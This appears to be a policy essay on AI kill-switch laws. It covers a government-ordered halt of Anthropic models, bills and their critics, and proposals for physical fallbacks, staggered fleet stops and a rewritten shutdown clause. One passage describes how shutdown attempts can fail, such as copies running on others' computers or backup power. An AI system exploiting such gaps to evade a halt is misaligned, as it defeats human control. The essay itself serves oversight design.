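The episode shows that an order aimed at some users can become a halt for all of them, because the company has to comply in a way it can carry out quickly. It gives little evidence about physical danger. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week and had tightly limited access to Mythos 5, so few factories or utilities could have depended on either. If a model had been running equipment for two years, the same order on a Friday evening could interrupt thousands of machines mid-task, with few staff on site.

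Anthropic objected that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Whether a kill switch makes things safer

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, cites the June episode in support of the bill. Lieu writes that the government had to improvise with an export rule and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Under the bill, Lieu says, it would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), also promises a graduated response. The July draft only partly supports these claims. It requires an emergency order to be proportionate,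 but the secretary only has to consider requiring the tools that a milder order would need.

Lieu also argues that kill switches are ordinary equipment in factories, subways, power grids and jet skis. The jet ski is a good example because it slows down and floats, but switching off a power grid would cause the blackout that load shedding is meant to prevent.

The safety instrumented system is a more useful comparison. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) mentions it as an established kind of emergency shutdown. It acts on a plant's valves, whereas most proposed AI kill switches act on the controller and not on the equipment it controls. A law modelled on the safety instrumented system would first specify what that equipment must do in a shutdown.

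In the Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose the bill, arguing that a kill switch will not fix the problem its supporters worry about and will create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. Their concern about infrastructure is reasonable, because a switch that can halt a model everywhere would attract intruders, who could use it to stop every plant that depends on the model.

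Still, a plant can lose its AI even if it has no kill switch. The network may fail, as it probably did for the robotaxis in Wuhan, or the supplier may go bankrupt. The plant needs a fallback in all these cases. This is the resilience that Bambauer and Nguyen want, and it would also make a kill switch much less dangerous to use.

Other critics think the proposals are too vague to work. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when using it is justified. Feldgoise and colleagues add that the person who can carry out a shutdown order may not work for the model's developer. They advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would end the incident. With physical equipment, that may be a switch at the plant's own interface, which disconnects one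 site and leaves the others running.

A halt may also fail to stop the AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six escalating responses, from monitoring the system to disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid. Each can fail. For example, a developer can't shut down copies running on someone else's computers, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough, and that current proposals concentrate on who should decide on a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out.

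Cutting the power to a data centre would also stop everything else in the building, which might include software that other plants need. Officials therefore need to know in advance where the model runs and which physical systems depend on it, whether they fear that the halt will fail or that it will hurt somebody. None of the bills requires a list of those systems.

### Details a law should settle

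A shutdown law should require the deployer to specify in writing the physical condition the equipment must end up in. For the chemical works, the batch might have to be below 40 °C, the drum outside, and the vapour in the hall below 0.2 percent. Legislators can't write such conditions for every machine, so they have to let the deployer set them, and the deployer may choose ones that are easy to meet. Each sector's regulator should therefore set a minimum, as Bryant Walker Smith proposes for automated cars.

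For each hazard, the deployer should also choose whether the system should cut power, brake under power, move somewhere safer or continue under a fallback. A single emergency button can start logic that chooses among these responses from sensor readings, so that a frightened person doesn't have to. If the sensors can't distinguish two situations, the deployer has to decide beforehand which wrong choice would do less harm.

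The time allowed can't be the same for every system, because a "reasonable" time could be a day for an office's heating and less than a second for a walking robot. The law could instead require the fallback to take effect within the process safety time, and require the deployer to state how long the end condition will last. Because deployers have an incentive to calculate these times optimistically, they should have to measure them and use the worst result, as engineers do for light curtains. If a person is the fallback, the measurements should include unannounced drills.

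The means of stopping should not depend on the model, its network or the developer's servers. An independent stop costs money and gives intruders another way in, though keeping the switch on site reduces that risk. If the government needs to intervene remotely, its order should start the plant's own fallback and should not be able to bypass it. A small utility that can't afford an independent stop can still use the AI for advice and let its ordinary controller move the valves.

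Deployers should test the fallback before they give the AI control and regularly afterwards. These tests can't prove that a fallback is highly reliable, because it takes 299 tests without a failure to show, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 would fail. At one test a year, that would take about three centuries. A test can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Tests are mainly useful for finding fallbacks that could never have worked, such as Hitomi's, which had the wrong thruster settings. Deployers can find many of these safely in a simulator before they test the real equipment at a quiet time.

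Fleets need staggered stops, even though staggering leaves a suspect model in control for longer. Suppose a company shuts down a model that controls 10,000 delivery robots by stopping them at an even rate over an hour. The robots run for half an hour longer on average than in an immediate halt, or 5,000 extra robot-hours in total. Suppose also that stopping them all at once would strand some on road crossings and cause one injury, which the slower halt avoids.

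| Injuries caused by the faulty model | Added by the slower halt | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 robot-hours | 0.05 | Staggered stop |
| One in 5,000 robot-hours | 1 | Equal |
| One in 1,000 robot-hours | 5 | Immediate stop |

The company won't know the injury rate precisely when it has to choose, so it should decide in advance what kinds of fault justify an immediate stop, such as robots no longer recognising people.

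Someone must have the authority to order an abrupt stop when continuing would be worse. Anyone standing next to a machine should be able to stop it. For a whole fleet or a model with many users, the law should name an official at the company and one at the regulator who can give the order. Either official may panic, or hesitate for fear of blame, and neither can see every site. A written test would help. It should let them order an abrupt stop if they expect continued operation, including a controlled wind-down, to do more harm. Both the developer and deployers should be able to challenge the order, but it should stay in force during an appeal because a dangerous model could do a lot of damage in that time.

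### Rewriting one clause

Montana's original duty to return a facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" could become:

1. Before an AI system controls a facility, the deployer shall state in writing the physical condition that the facility must reach if the system stops, the kind of stop for each hazard, and how long the facility can remain in that condition.
2. The deployer shall install a means of ending the AI system's control that works without the AI system, its network or its supplier. Using it shall start a fallback that brings the facility to the stated condition.
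3. The fallback shall take effect before the loss of control could injure anyone or interrupt an essential service. The deployer shall measure the time this takes.
4. The deployer shall test the fallback before first use, every year, and after any change to the facility that could affect it.
5. The person in charge of the facility may order an abrupt stop if continued operation, including the fallback, would be more dangerous.

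Suppose an AI model controls the pumps that fill a town's water tower. The tower holds up to 1,200 cubic metres and now contains 900, and the town uses 200 an hour. If the pumps stop when the model stops, the tower will be empty in four and a half hours. If they keep running at their last rate of 500 cubic metres an hour, the tower will overflow after one hour.

Under the original clause, the utility could plan for an operator to drive to the pumping station within two hours and argue that this was reasonable, even though the tower might have been overflowing for an hour by then. Under the rewritten clause, the utility would have to state a safe range, say 300 to 1,100 cubic metres. It could install one float switch that starts the pumps at the lower level and another that stops them at the upper one. The switches work without a model or network and would give the operator time to arrive.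 If the same model also sets the chlorine dose, the utility needs a second fallback, such as a simple controller that adds chlorine in proportion to the measured flow.
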